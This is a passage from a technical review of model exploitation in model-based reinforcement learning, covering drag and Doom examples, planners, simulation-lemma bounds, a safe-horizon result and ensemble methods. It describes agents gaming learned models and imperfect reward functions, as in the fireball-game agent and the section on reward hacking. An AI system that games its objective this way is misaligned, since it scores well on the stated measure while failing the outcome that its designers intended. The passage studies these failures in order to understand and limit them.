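Up to a throttle of 0.1, the predicted and real rewards rise together, so optimising the policy in the model also improves its performance on the real vehicle. The two rewards diverge at speed 1, where the recorded data end, but this point can't be identified from the predicted reward alone. The fully optimised policy earns a lower real reward than the 0 a vehicle would earn by never moving.

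The straight line underestimates the drag at every speed above 1, so the errors here do not average zero. If the line had overestimated the drag at those speeds, the optimiser would have kept to low throttles, where the real reward is never below zero. That mistake could have reduced the real reward by at most 0.5, whereas the optimistic error reduces it by 2.34.

### How updates move the policy

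Policy training generates new candidates as it goes, so the errors it can exploit aren't limited to those in a fixed list of candidates. In a typical method, the program samples a batch of rollouts with some randomness in the actions, then makes the actions that led to above-average predicted returns more likely. A few of these rollouts stray outside the data. The update makes the policy less likely to revisit regions where the model's errors lower the predicted return, and more likely to revisit regions where they raise it. In the second case, the next batch contains more rollouts that start from the edge of the data and stray further.

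Kurutach and colleagues describe policy optimisation as steering the policy towards regions it has rarely visited, where the model's errors raise the policy's predicted return. Each update changes the share of time the policy spends in each state, and that share grows fastest where the errors raise the predicted return.

The gradient of the predicted return has two parts:

$$\nabla \hat{J} = \nabla J + \nabla(\hat{J} - J).$$

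The first part improves the real return, and the second increases the model's overestimate. Early in training the first part is often larger, so the real and predicted returns both rise. Near the best real policy, $\nabla J$ approaches zero, and any remaining gradient comes from the error. At a throttle of 0.1 in the drag example, the slope of the real reward is 0 and the slope of the predicted reward is 5, so an optimiser that follows the predicted slope will go past the best real policy.

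### Slopes that training did not check

Some methods make the problem worse by differentiating through the model. In backpropagation through time, the program applies the chain rule to a whole rollout to calculate how each action affects the later rewards. With the later actions held fixed, the effect of the first action on the state after $H$ steps is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{s}_H}{\partial a_0} = \frac{\partial \hat{f}}{\partial s}\bigg|_{H-1} \cdots \frac{\partial \hat{f}}{\partial s}\bigg|_{1} \; \frac{\partial \hat{f}}{\partial a}\bigg|_{0}.$$

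Every factor is a derivative of the learned model. The one-step loss compares predicted states with recorded states but not their derivatives, so a model can predict well and still have the wrong derivatives. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(100x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its derivative reaches 1.

The straight-line model of air drag has the same fault on a smaller scale. At speed 1 its predicted drag is still fairly accurate, and its one-step prediction is wrong by only 0.017, but its slope is 0.1 where the real slope is 0.2. The steady speed responds to the throttle in inverse proportion to that slope, so the model predicts a response of 10 where the real one is 5.

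The alternative is a likelihood-ratio method, which uses the model only to simulate actions and compare their predicted returns. It needs no derivatives of the dynamics. Kurutach and colleagues compared the two approaches with a single learned model. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a likelihood-ratio method that limits how far each update can change the policy, was more stable than backpropagation and produced much better final policies.

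A product of many derivatives can explode or vanish even when each one is correct, so wrong slopes are not the only possible reason for that result. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) separated the two effects by computing gradients through both the real dynamics of a simple pendulum and a learned model of them. The gradients through the real dynamics neither exploded nor vanished. Through the learned model, their variance rose much more as the rollouts became longer. For an older gradient-based method, the signal-to-noise ratio deteriorated badly beyond ten steps. On this task, at least, the learned model caused most of the trouble.

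### One model and a swimming robot

Better gradients do not prevent exploitation, as Kurutach and colleagues showed with Swimmer. They replaced the ensemble of models in their algorithm with a single neural network and left the rest unchanged. In each round, TRPO improved the policy using the network's predictions, and they compared the policy's predicted return with its return in MuJoCo.

By the end of the policy updates in each round, the predicted return had risen and the real return had fallen. TRPO does not use the model's derivatives, so errors in them cannot explain this. The new data from each round did not quickly fix the problem, because the next round of optimisation exploited other errors. This result comes from a plot of the two returns for one robot. Tests on other robots suggest the same thing, since using more models helped most on HalfCheetah and Ant, whose dynamics are harder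 to learn and leave more errors to exploit.

Early stopping is the usual defence against overfitting, and Kurutach and colleagues also applied it to the policy. They set aside some starting states and stopped updating the policy when the predicted return from those states stopped improving. This helped only partly, because the same model calculated the return and tended to make the same mistakes from every starting state. In the drag example, the model predicts a steady speed of 10.2 at full throttle whatever the starting speed, so testing the policy from held-out starting speeds would not reveal the error. The check can detect a policy that works only from particular starting states, but not a mistake in the model's transitions.

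### The fireball game

Ha and Schmidhuber directly observed a policy exploiting a learned model. They trained an agent inside a model of a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average score of 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the task.

The world model compressed each frame to 64 numbers. A recurrent network then predicted a probability distribution for the next compressed frame and the chance that the agent would die. The policy was a linear function with 1,088 parameters, trained on survival time alone with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tries many parameter settings and searches further around the best ones. The agent still found the movements that kept fireballs from forming or made them vanish, so exploitation requires neither a large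 policy nor gradients.

The agent's inputs included the recurrent network's hidden state, which serves as the simulated game's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state, and suggest that it helps the agent find actions that manipulate that state.

They made exploitation harder by adding randomness. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the program samples from the predicted distribution. At a low temperature, it nearly always takes the most likely outcome. For each temperature they trained an agent in the model and then tested it 100 times in the real game:

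| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A policy that acted at random scored 210 ± 108 in the real game.

The top row is weak evidence of exploitation, although it is the most dramatic. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never shot, whatever the agent did, because the sampling could not switch to the outcome in which a fireball forms. Nearly every policy would have survived in that model, so the agent had nothing to exploit or learn. At a temperature of 1.0, the agent scored 277 more in the model than in the game. This result fits the observed tricks better, although the scores vary widely.

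At a temperature of 1.15, the agent instead scored higher in the real game than in the simulated one. The model's fireballs moved less predictably than real ones, which made the simulated game harder and made tricks that depended on precise predictions less reliable. But too much randomness makes the simulated game too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing agents in the real game, which offline training does not allow.

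### Planners

Many model-based agents plan instead of relying only on a trained policy. At each step, a planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted return, which is called trajectory optimisation. In model predictive control, the agent executes only the first action, observes the real result and plans again. The planner maximises a prediction, as policy training does, so it can exploit the model's errors in the same way.

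In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) describe planning as an agent's adversarial attack on its own model. Just as an attacker adjusts an image until a classifier gives a chosen answer, a planner adjusts the actions until the model predicts a high return. Boney and colleagues argue that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to find a plan that exploits the model's errors.

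Boney and colleagues' first demonstration uses a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a recurrent network on records of conventional controllers that moved the plant between randomly chosen targets, and used gradients to plan an increase in output from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The planned valve settings changed abruptly, unlike those of the conventional controllers. When they carried out the plan, the reactor departed from the predicted course and exceeded its pressure limit of 300 kilopascals.

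Plans seem more likely to exploit model errors when there are more controls. Boney and colleagues trained models on five episodes each of Cartpole, in which a cart with a single motor balances a pole, and HalfCheetah, which has more joints to control. They optimised plans with Adam, which follows gradients, and with the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them. On Cartpole, predicted and real rewards agreed for both methods. On HalfCheetah, Adam's plans had high predicted rewards but much lower real ones, and the gap was smaller for the cross-entropy method.

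Replanning did not prevent this. Each new plan started from the previous solution, so the optimiser in effect ran more iterations on every action. In a test with three well-trained HalfCheetah models, the cross-entropy method achieved an average return of 10,955, while Adam's actions drove the simulator into unstable states. When Boney and colleagues subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar trajectories, Adam reached 12,796. Adam could therefore find good plans, and it had failed earlier because the unpenalised predictions favoured bad ones. These models were ensembles trained for 300 episodes, so using several models and a fair amount of data had not been enough to protect a strong optimiser from model errors.

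A planner can limit the problem by searching less widely. The robot controller in *Back on Track* (2026) starts planning when the robot's usual policy gets into difficulty. It needs varied candidate actions to recover, but implausible ones take the world model outside its training data, so the planner samples around the action the usual policy would have taken. According to the paper, this reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it.

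Dream-MPC restricts the search further by taking five action sequences from a trained policy and improving each with a single gradient step. Spieler and Behnke tested whether a version without an uncertainty penalty exploited the model's errors on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which one motor must swing a two-link pendulum upright. They compared predicted and actual returns over three training runs, with ten test episodes each, and found only small differences. They suggest that the rollouts were short enough to stay accurate and that replanning at every step corrected the remaining errors.

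An agent can therefore optimise against a learned model without exploiting its errors. The conditions were favourable, however, because the task has a single control, the agent had collected its own data throughout training, and the planner changed the policy's actions very little. Spieler and Behnke also found that a longer horizon or more gradient steps lowered performance in some environments, possibly because the model was inaccurate. On Dog Run, which has 38 controls, the errors they found were in the learned values that stand in for rewards beyond the end of the rollout. In one of the agents they tested, these values were too high early in training and too low at the end.

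More search does not always produce a better result. On a hopping task, an older gradient-based planner that refines 1,000 random action sequences used 120,000 model evaluations per step and scored 3, while Dream-MPC used 75 and scored 298. Much of the advantage must come from the trained policy, since Dream-MPC's underlying agent scored 182 without planning, but the older planner's extra search did not make up for its poor starting point.

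A gap between predicted and real return can have causes other than exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares a gradient-based planner with several that rely on sampling. All of them predicted returns that were too high, by 2.05 to 2.19 with ten-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans. The paper attributes this mainly to the learned value at the end of each plan, which is deliberately trained towards the upper end of the likely returns. If gradients had been exploiting the model, the gradient-based planner should have overestimated returns by much more than the others. Without sampling, it overestimated the most at the longer horizons, but only slightly. When the planner combined gradients with sampling, the paper found no evidence that it exploited the model more than sampling alone.

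### Prediction error and control

Training fits a model to recorded transitions, and a planner then uses the model to maximise reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) calls the difference between these aims objective mismatch. The paper measures fit by log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns more probability to the recorded next states. If a better fit always led to better control, likelihood and reward would be closely correlated.

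They trained 1,000 models of Cartpole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, and ran a planner with each. On Cartpole, the correlation between a model's likelihood and the planner's reward was 0.59 when they measured likelihood on expert trajectories, 0.34 on data the agent had gathered while learning, and −0.06 on points spread over the whole state space. On HalfCheetah, it was 0.07 on expert trajectories, 0.46 on the agent's data and 0.19 on the spread-out points. Likelihood therefore predicted reward moderately at best, and sometimes not at all. When they trained on the spread-out Cartpole points, the reward peaked and then fell while the loss on held-out data was still improving.

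Lambert and colleagues then deliberately altered a Cartpole network with which the planner earned a reward of 176, close to expert level. They changed only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, and used CMA-ES to search for values that lowered the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood on held-out data fell. The reward dropped to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly, so a validation test would have ranked the altered model higher. The planned actions looked much the same as before except for one peak, at step 25. The experiment shows that such models exist very close to a good one, but not how common they are, because ordinary training doesn't search for them.

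*Objective Mismatch* is about choosing a model rather than a policy or plan, but the problem it describes and exploitation both arise because a model's average error can be small even when its local error is large. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the loss from planning depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans the planner considers. If a large model error gives one of those plans the lowest predicted cost, a planner that minimises predicted cost will choose it.

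Conversely, large errors do no harm if they leave the ranking of the plans unchanged. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), two world models differed by a factor of eight in mean squared error on a control task without obstacles, but planning with the two gave statistically indistinguishable results. In the paper's main comparison of the models, performance was equivalent with four different planners and with a policy trained on imagined rollouts.

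### Failures that remain with a perfect model

An agent that plans in a learned model can fail for reasons other than exploiting the model's errors. One way to test for exploitation is to replace the model with the real simulator and keep the search the same. The simulator has no model errors to exploit, so any remaining failure must have another cause.

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, ran this test on 16 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object. Their planner simulated five steps ahead, scored each action sequence by how close it came to a target state, and replanned after every step. With targets five steps away, it succeeded in 92% of episodes when it used the real simulator and in 76% when it used a learned world model. With targets twenty steps away, it succeeded in 41% with the simulator and 40%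 with the learned model.

Inaccurate predictions may explain much of the 16-point difference at the shorter distance, although the two versions also measured closeness differently. Prediction errors cannot explain the drop to 41%, because the simulator's predictions were exact. Alrasheed and colleagues attribute that drop to the scoring. A gripper may have to move away from the target before it can grasp an object, and a score based on distance penalises this detour. When the target is far beyond the end of the rollout, good and bad action sequences also finish at similar distances from it, so the planner has little basis for choosing between them.

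Two further tests support this explanation. A world model with 81 times as many parameters made better predictions but could not guide the choice of actions towards more distant targets. On three tasks where the planner always failed, searching ten times as many candidates also failed in all 60 attempts.

On eight of the tasks, Alrasheed and colleagues extended the rollout to twenty steps so that it could reach the target, and cut the number of candidates to keep the computation the same. Success with the learned model rose from 17% to 29%. If exploitation had been the main problem, success would probably have fallen, because the extra steps would have given the planner more errors to exploit. But with the real simulator, the same change raised success from 4% to 46%, so prediction errors may have become a larger part of the problem once the rollout could reach the target.

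## What can be guaranteed when the model is wrong

Experiments measure how much a model's errors reduce performance on particular tasks, but a guarantee has to cover every policy that an optimiser might choose. Such guarantees assume a limit on the model's error and use it to bound the gap between the predicted return and the real one. The known bounds are tight, but they weaken quickly as the planning horizon grows, and they require the model to be accurate wherever the policy can go.

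### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved for environments with finitely many states. If every transition probability and average reward in a model is close enough to the real one, any policy has nearly the same discounted return in both. Later work uses a simpler form, which measures the model's error at a state and action by the total variation distance

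$$\delta(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \left| P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) \right| .$$

This is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. It is 0 for an exact prediction and 1 when the predicted and real next states have nothing in common. Let $\delta$ be the largest value over all states and actions, and let the rewards be known and lie between 0 and 1. Write $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective horizon, which is also the highest possible return: 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. The lemma is then

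$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s)| \le \gamma\,\delta\,h^2 .$$

The proof takes a few lines. The value of a state is the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state, in the model as in reality. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards. With $PV$ for the average of $V$ over next states, adding and subtracting $\hat{P}V$ gives

$$V - \hat{V} = \gamma\,(P - \hat{P})V + \gamma\,\hat{P}(V - \hat{V}).$$

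The first term is at most $\gamma\delta h$, because the model moves at most a share $\delta$ of the probability to the wrong states and the values of two states differ by at most $h$. The second term is the same value error one step later, so it is at most $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest value error. Together these give $\Delta \le \gamma\delta h + \gamma\Delta$, which rearranges to $\Delta \le \gamma\delta h^2$. One factor of $h$ appears because a wrong transition can affect all the rewards that follow it, and the other because the model can make such an error at each of about $h$ steps. Rewards that are wrong by up to $\epsilon_R$ add at most $\epsilon_R h$ to the value error.

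For long horizons the bound soon becomes useless. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $h = 100$ it allows an error of 198, although no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this to the recursion, which misplaces a fresh 2% of the probability at every step and carries on after all of it is already in the wrong place. They kept track of the overlap between the real and predicted distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a share $1-\delta$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains after $t$ steps, and only the rest can cause an error:

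$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s)| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[1 - (1-\delta)^t\right] = h - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)} = \frac{\gamma\delta h^2}{1 + \gamma\delta h} .$$

The last expression is the old bound divided by $1 + \gamma\delta h$. When $\delta h$ is small, the two bounds are nearly equal, and the error can grow with the square of the horizon. When $\delta h$ is large, the new bound levels off below $h$. In the example, the new bound is 66 and the old one is 198.

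Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. Scarce data could produce such a case, as an example adapted from their construction shows. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down for good. A hundred records of the running machine have a 37% chance of containing no breakdown, and a model fitted to records without one predicts that the machine will run forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the predicted return is 100 and the real one is 50.25, exactly the gap the bound allows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness of such bounds that improvement has to come from how the model is trained, because better analysis of the same error can add little.

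The lemma compares one policy in two environments, but an optimiser also chooses the policy. Let $B$ be the bound on the value error, $\hat{\pi}$ the best policy in the model and $\pi^*$ the best in reality. The model underestimates the value of $\pi^*$ by at most $B$ and overestimates that of $\hat{\pi}$ by at most $B$, and its predicted return for $\hat{\pi}$ is at least as high as for $\pi^*$. The true return of $\hat{\pi}$ is therefore at most $2B$ below that of $\pi^*$. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the same argument to show that selection by predicted value picks the truly best candidate whenever its true lead over the second best exceeds twice the largest value error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a model error of 0.0001, $2B$ is about 2 out of a possible 100. With an error of 0.01, it is 99.5, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

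### Near misses

Total variation distance ignores how far apart two states are. In the drag example, the learned model's one-step error within its data is at most 0.017. But the model predicts one speed with probability 1, and the real system produces a different speed with probability 1, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as for a wild guess. The walking robots have the same problem because their dynamics are deterministic and their states continuous. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore favours the Wasserstein distance, the measure Asadi and colleagues used, which depends on how far probability has to move.

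For deterministic dynamics, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound of this kind. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance between the real next state and the predicted one, and let $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ be the sensitivities of the dynamics, the reward and the policy to their inputs. With a known reward function,

$$|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma L_r (1 + L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\left(1 - \gamma L_f (1 + L_\pi)\right)}\;\varepsilon ,$$

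provided that $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$. Near misses now count as small errors, but the condition is severe. If the dynamics neither stretch nor shrink differences ($L_f = 1$) and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then $L_\pi$ has to be below about 0.01, so the policy may hardly react to the state at all. A balancing robot has to react strongly. Its reactions usually correct deviations, but the bound treats each of them as a possible amplifier.

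### Planning less far ahead

Because the possible error grows so fast with the horizon, one remedy is to plan over a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate the policy. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish two discount factors. The evaluation discount is part of the task and is used to measure how good a policy is. The planning discount is a setting of the algorithm, and engineers had often lowered it to save computation. Jiang and colleagues showed that lowering it can also produce a better policy when the model is learned from limited data.

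One explanation treats planning as a kind of curve fitting, in which the policies are the candidate curves. With the rewards fixed, the candidates are the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. With a planning discount of 0, only immediate reward matters, so there is just one candidate (barring ties). As the discount rises, policies can join the set but never leave it, and near 1 the set contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. A larger set gives errors in the estimated transitions more chances to make a bad policy look best. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this problem planner overfitting.

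Suppose that the data contain $n$ samples of every state and action, and that rewards are between 0 and 1. Write $h_{\text{eval}}$ and $h$ for the effective horizons of evaluation and planning, and $|\Pi_h|$ for the number of policies in the set. With probability at least $1-p$, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\underbrace{h_{\text{eval}} - h}_{\text{short-sightedness}} \;+\; \underbrace{2h^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_h|}{p}}}_{\text{overfitting}} .$$

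A longer planning horizon reduces the first term and increases the second, so the bound is lowest at an intermediate horizon, which gets longer with more data. The formula predicts the direction of this effect better than its size. With ten states, two actions, an evaluation horizon of 100, $p = 0.05$ and all 1,024 policies in the set, the best horizon is about 3 when every state-action pair has 1,000 samples, and the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 98 out of 100. With 100,000 samples per pair, the best horizon is about 30 and the bound is still 85.

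The experiments are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size with an evaluation discount of 0.99, and drew datasets of 5 to 50 short episodes of random actions from each. They fitted a model to each dataset and computed its optimal policy exactly for a range of planning discounts. The discount with the best real return averaged well below 0.99 at every dataset size, and it rose with the amount of data in almost every environment. In a related test, the predicted return improved steadily as the planning discount increased, while the real return improved and then fell. The same pattern appeared in a planner with an accurate simulator but a limited number of sampled rollouts. Its best search depth increased as the number of rollouts went from 5,000 to 100,000.

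*POMRL* (2022) finds that prior knowledge of the transitions, like more data, lengthens the best planning horizon. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) treats the choice of horizon as a trade-off between bias and variance that depends on the structure of the environment, and suggests that the discount factor could vary by state.

A user with only offline data can choose the planning discount by cross-validation. Jiang and colleagues split the transitions into three parts, planned in a model fitted to two parts, and evaluated the policy in a model fitted to the third, then rotated the parts. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount for every amount of data tested. They caution that a small validation set gives biased estimates, because the return is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities. Like any test on held-out data, the method also cannot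 detect model errors in regions the data do not cover.

The theory has that limit too. It assumes samples of every state and action, so it covers noisy estimates but not extrapolation. In the drag example, where the error is pure extrapolation, a shorter horizon still helps somewhat. An extra unit of throttle lowers the reward by 5 now and adds a unit of speed from the next step. The learned model multiplies that extra speed by 0.9 at each step, so the discounted gain is $\gamma/(1-0.9\gamma)$. This exceeds 5 only when $\gamma$ is above 10/11, an effective horizon of 11 steps. A planner with a longer horizon chooses full throttle and gets a real reward of −1.84 per step. With a shorter horizon, it chooses no throttle and gets 0 at the steady speed. No planning discount makes the planner choose a throttle of 0.1, which would give 0.5, because the learned model omits the drag that makes a moderate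 throttle best.

### Policies in the wrong order

A bound on the value error limits how wrong a predicted return can be, but choosing a policy depends on how the returns rank. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitability as the existence of a pair of policies that two transition models rank in opposite order. The definition is relative to a task and a set of allowed policies, so one might hope that some reasonable set of policies contains no such pair.

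The hope fails for large policy sets. The theorem says that two models are exploitable on every policy set that contains an open subset, unless one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if every policy in the set has the same return in it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. A set contains an open subset if, around some policy in the set, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The result holds for environments with finitely many states and actions.

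The proof compares the gradients of the real and predicted returns, which at any policy point in the directions where each return rises fastest. Suppose that, in two of the action probabilities, the real return's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the predicted return's is $(1, 1)$. A small step in the direction $(-1, 2)$ lowers the real return and raises the predicted one, so the predicted returns rank the policies before and after the step in the wrong order. Such a step exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions. The drag example has only one setting to adjust, so the gradients are slopes, and they have opposite signs above a throttle of 0.1.

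That leaves models whose gradients point the same way at every policy in the open subset. In a finite environment, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and an equation between such functions that holds throughout a small region holds everywhere. The gradients therefore agree over the whole space of policies, so the predicted return rises exactly when the real one does, and the models are equivalent.

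The theorem still applies if we consider only policies within a fixed margin of the best return, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain an open subset. But if the margin refers to the real return, misranking two policies in the first set can lower that return by no more than the margin. The theorem does not cover many of the policies people train in practice. Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball-dodging agent exploited its model, but it had 1,088 parameters and a vast number of possible states, so the set of policies it could represent contains no open subset of the policy space.

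A finite list of policies may or may not be safe. In the drag example, the model orders throttles of 0.05 and 0.1 correctly but orders 0.1 and 0.2 incorrectly. For errors in the reward function, every finite list has a useful imperfect reward that puts no pair in the wrong order, apart from some degenerate cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the corresponding result for transition models is false. Its counterexample has three policies, one that collects the full reward at every step, one that collects some reward and one that never collects any, and every possible transition model ranks them in that order. No two models disagree, so there is no exploitation in the example, but there is also no imperfect model that differs in its ordering and is still safe. Whether some workable condition would guarantee safety for finite lists is an open question.

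### A tolerance and a safe horizon

Small misrankings hardly matter, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some pair of policies is in opposite order and both gaps, the real one and the predicted one, exceed $\varepsilon$. For such a pair, the value errors of the two policies add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them exceeds $\varepsilon$. If Lobel and Parr's bound is at most $\varepsilon$, no such pair exists. Setting the bound equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $h$ gives the longest horizon with this protection, which the paper calls the safe horizon:

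$$H = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}},$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. Up to this effective horizon, no policy set contains an $\varepsilon$-exploiting pair. The formula is tight, because for any longer horizon there are two models with error $\delta$ that do have one. In that example, one of two actions is safe and the other ends all future reward with probability $\delta$, and the model has them the wrong way round.

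With a tolerance of 1, the most that a single step can earn, the formula reduces to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. If the error falls with the square root of the number of samples, as in the bound that Ni and colleagues give, a model needs about 10,000 times as much data to extend the safe horizon from 11 to 101. Part of this cost comes from holding the tolerance fixed while the returns grow. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the highest possible return, the same bound gives a safe horizon of $1 + 1/(9\delta)$:

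| Model error $\delta$ | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance 10% of highest return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The definition misses some harmful policies because it requires both gaps to exceed the tolerance. At a tolerance of 1, a policy that leads by 0.01 in the model and trails by 5 in reality does not count as exploiting, but an optimiser would choose it. Within the safe horizon, the earlier argument limits the value error to at most $\varepsilon$, so the chosen policy falls short of the best policy by at most $2\varepsilon$.

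### Wrong rewards

The ranking definition comes from work on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on an imperfect reward function and badly on the intended one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order in the same environment. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter. They proved that when the set of policies contains an open subset, any two reward functions are hackable unless they are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

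Skalse and colleagues' proof does not carry over to transition models. The return is linear in the rewards, since it is the sum of each reward multiplied by the discounted number of visits to its state and action. But transition probabilities affect the return nonlinearly, through the visits, and they must be nonnegative and sum to 1. The gradient argument avoids both difficulties because it uses only the returns, and it gives Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case.

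Exploitation implies hacking in the sense that a wrong reward can reproduce any misranking of two policies that a wrong model causes. Suppose a wrong model ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$, but $\pi$ is better in the real environment. Define a new reward for each state and action as the number of visits $\pi'$ makes there in the real environment minus the number $\pi$ makes. Under this reward, $\pi'$ beats $\pi$ in the real environment.

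The converse fails, because mistakes about rewards can cause misrankings that mistakes about transitions cannot. Suppose the true reward in every state is 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for pressing the right, and the imperfect reward is the reverse. This pair of rewards is hackable, because always pressing left earns more than always pressing right under the true reward but less under the imperfect one. No error in the transitions can reverse the order of these two policies, because the return does not depend on which states the agent visits.

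### Where the data are missing

The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but it does not show that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict for this reason. It counts complicated behaviour that scores badly on the imperfect reward and well on the true one, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. They suggest weighting misrankings by how likely the optimiser is to encounter them, which would require a theory of the path that optimisation takes.

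The tight bound can also be far above the actual misranking in a particular environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares pairs of models of a three-state environment with a discount factor of 0.9, using a family of policies with one adjustable parameter. In one pair, with an error of 0.14, the second model blended the first with random jumps. It ranked every policy in the family correctly, although the bound allowed misrankings of up to 5.58. Of two pairs found by computer search, one had an error of 0.81 and a largest misranking of 0.66, while the other had an error of 0.64 and a largest misranking of 4.35, so the model with the smaller error was more exploitable. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) calls exploitation essentially unavoidable for imperfect models but says that in practice it is concentrated where epistemic uncertainty is high.

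The guarantee is weakest in regions the data do not cover. $\delta$ is the worst error over all states and actions, so a single uncovered pair can bring it close to 1. The safe horizon is then about $1 + \varepsilon$, or two steps with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 1, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The user cannot measure $\delta$ from held-out data, which give only the average error over recorded states and actions.

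A less demanding version of the lemma averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits. The proof expresses the value difference as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the policy's path, so the average can replace the maximum in $\gamma\delta h^2$. Suppose the model is completely wrong where a policy spends 1% of its discounted time, and exact elsewhere. With an effective horizon of 10, the predicted return is off by at most 0.9 out of 10. With a horizon of 100, it may be off by 99 out of 100. The average must also be taken over the states and actions that the optimised policy visits, and optimisation increases the time spent where errors raise the predicted return.

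Kearns and Singh applied their lemma only to known states, those in which the agent had tried every action often enough. They built a model of these states alone, in which every transition out of them leads to one extra state that earns nothing and has no exit. Because real rewards are never negative, a policy earns at least as much in the real environment as in an exact version of this reduced one. The version estimated from data can therefore overestimate a policy's return by no more than the small error that remains in the known states, so policies cannot exploit the lack of data about other states.

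This protection has two drawbacks. First, in Kearns and Singh's proof, the number of visits needed to make a state known grows with the fourth power of the number of states and up to the eighth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon can multiply it by 256. Second, a good policy that has to pass through unknown states looks worthless in the reduced model. Their agent can overcome the second drawback by exploring. They prove that either the reduced model already contains a nearly optimal policy, or some policy has a good chance of reaching an unknown state within the horizon, where the agent can gather the missing data. An offline learner cannot explore, so it has to settle for the best policy that stays among the known states.

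## Sampling each step from an ensemble of models

The guarantees above depend on the model's largest error, which nobody can measure in regions without data. A more practical safeguard is to fit several models to the same data and train the policy on all of them. The models' predictions are similar where the data determine the answer but differ elsewhere, so a policy that gains reward from one model's error may lose reward under another model. Kurutach and colleagues used this idea in Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization (ME-TRPO) in 2018.

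### The algorithm

ME-TRPO keeps the loop of collecting data, fitting a model and improving the policy, but changes how the last two steps work:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment for 3,000 time steps (6,000 for Humanoid) and add the transitions to the dataset.
2. Fit $K$ neural networks to the dataset. They have the same architecture and differ only in their initial weights and in the order in which they receive the batches of training data.
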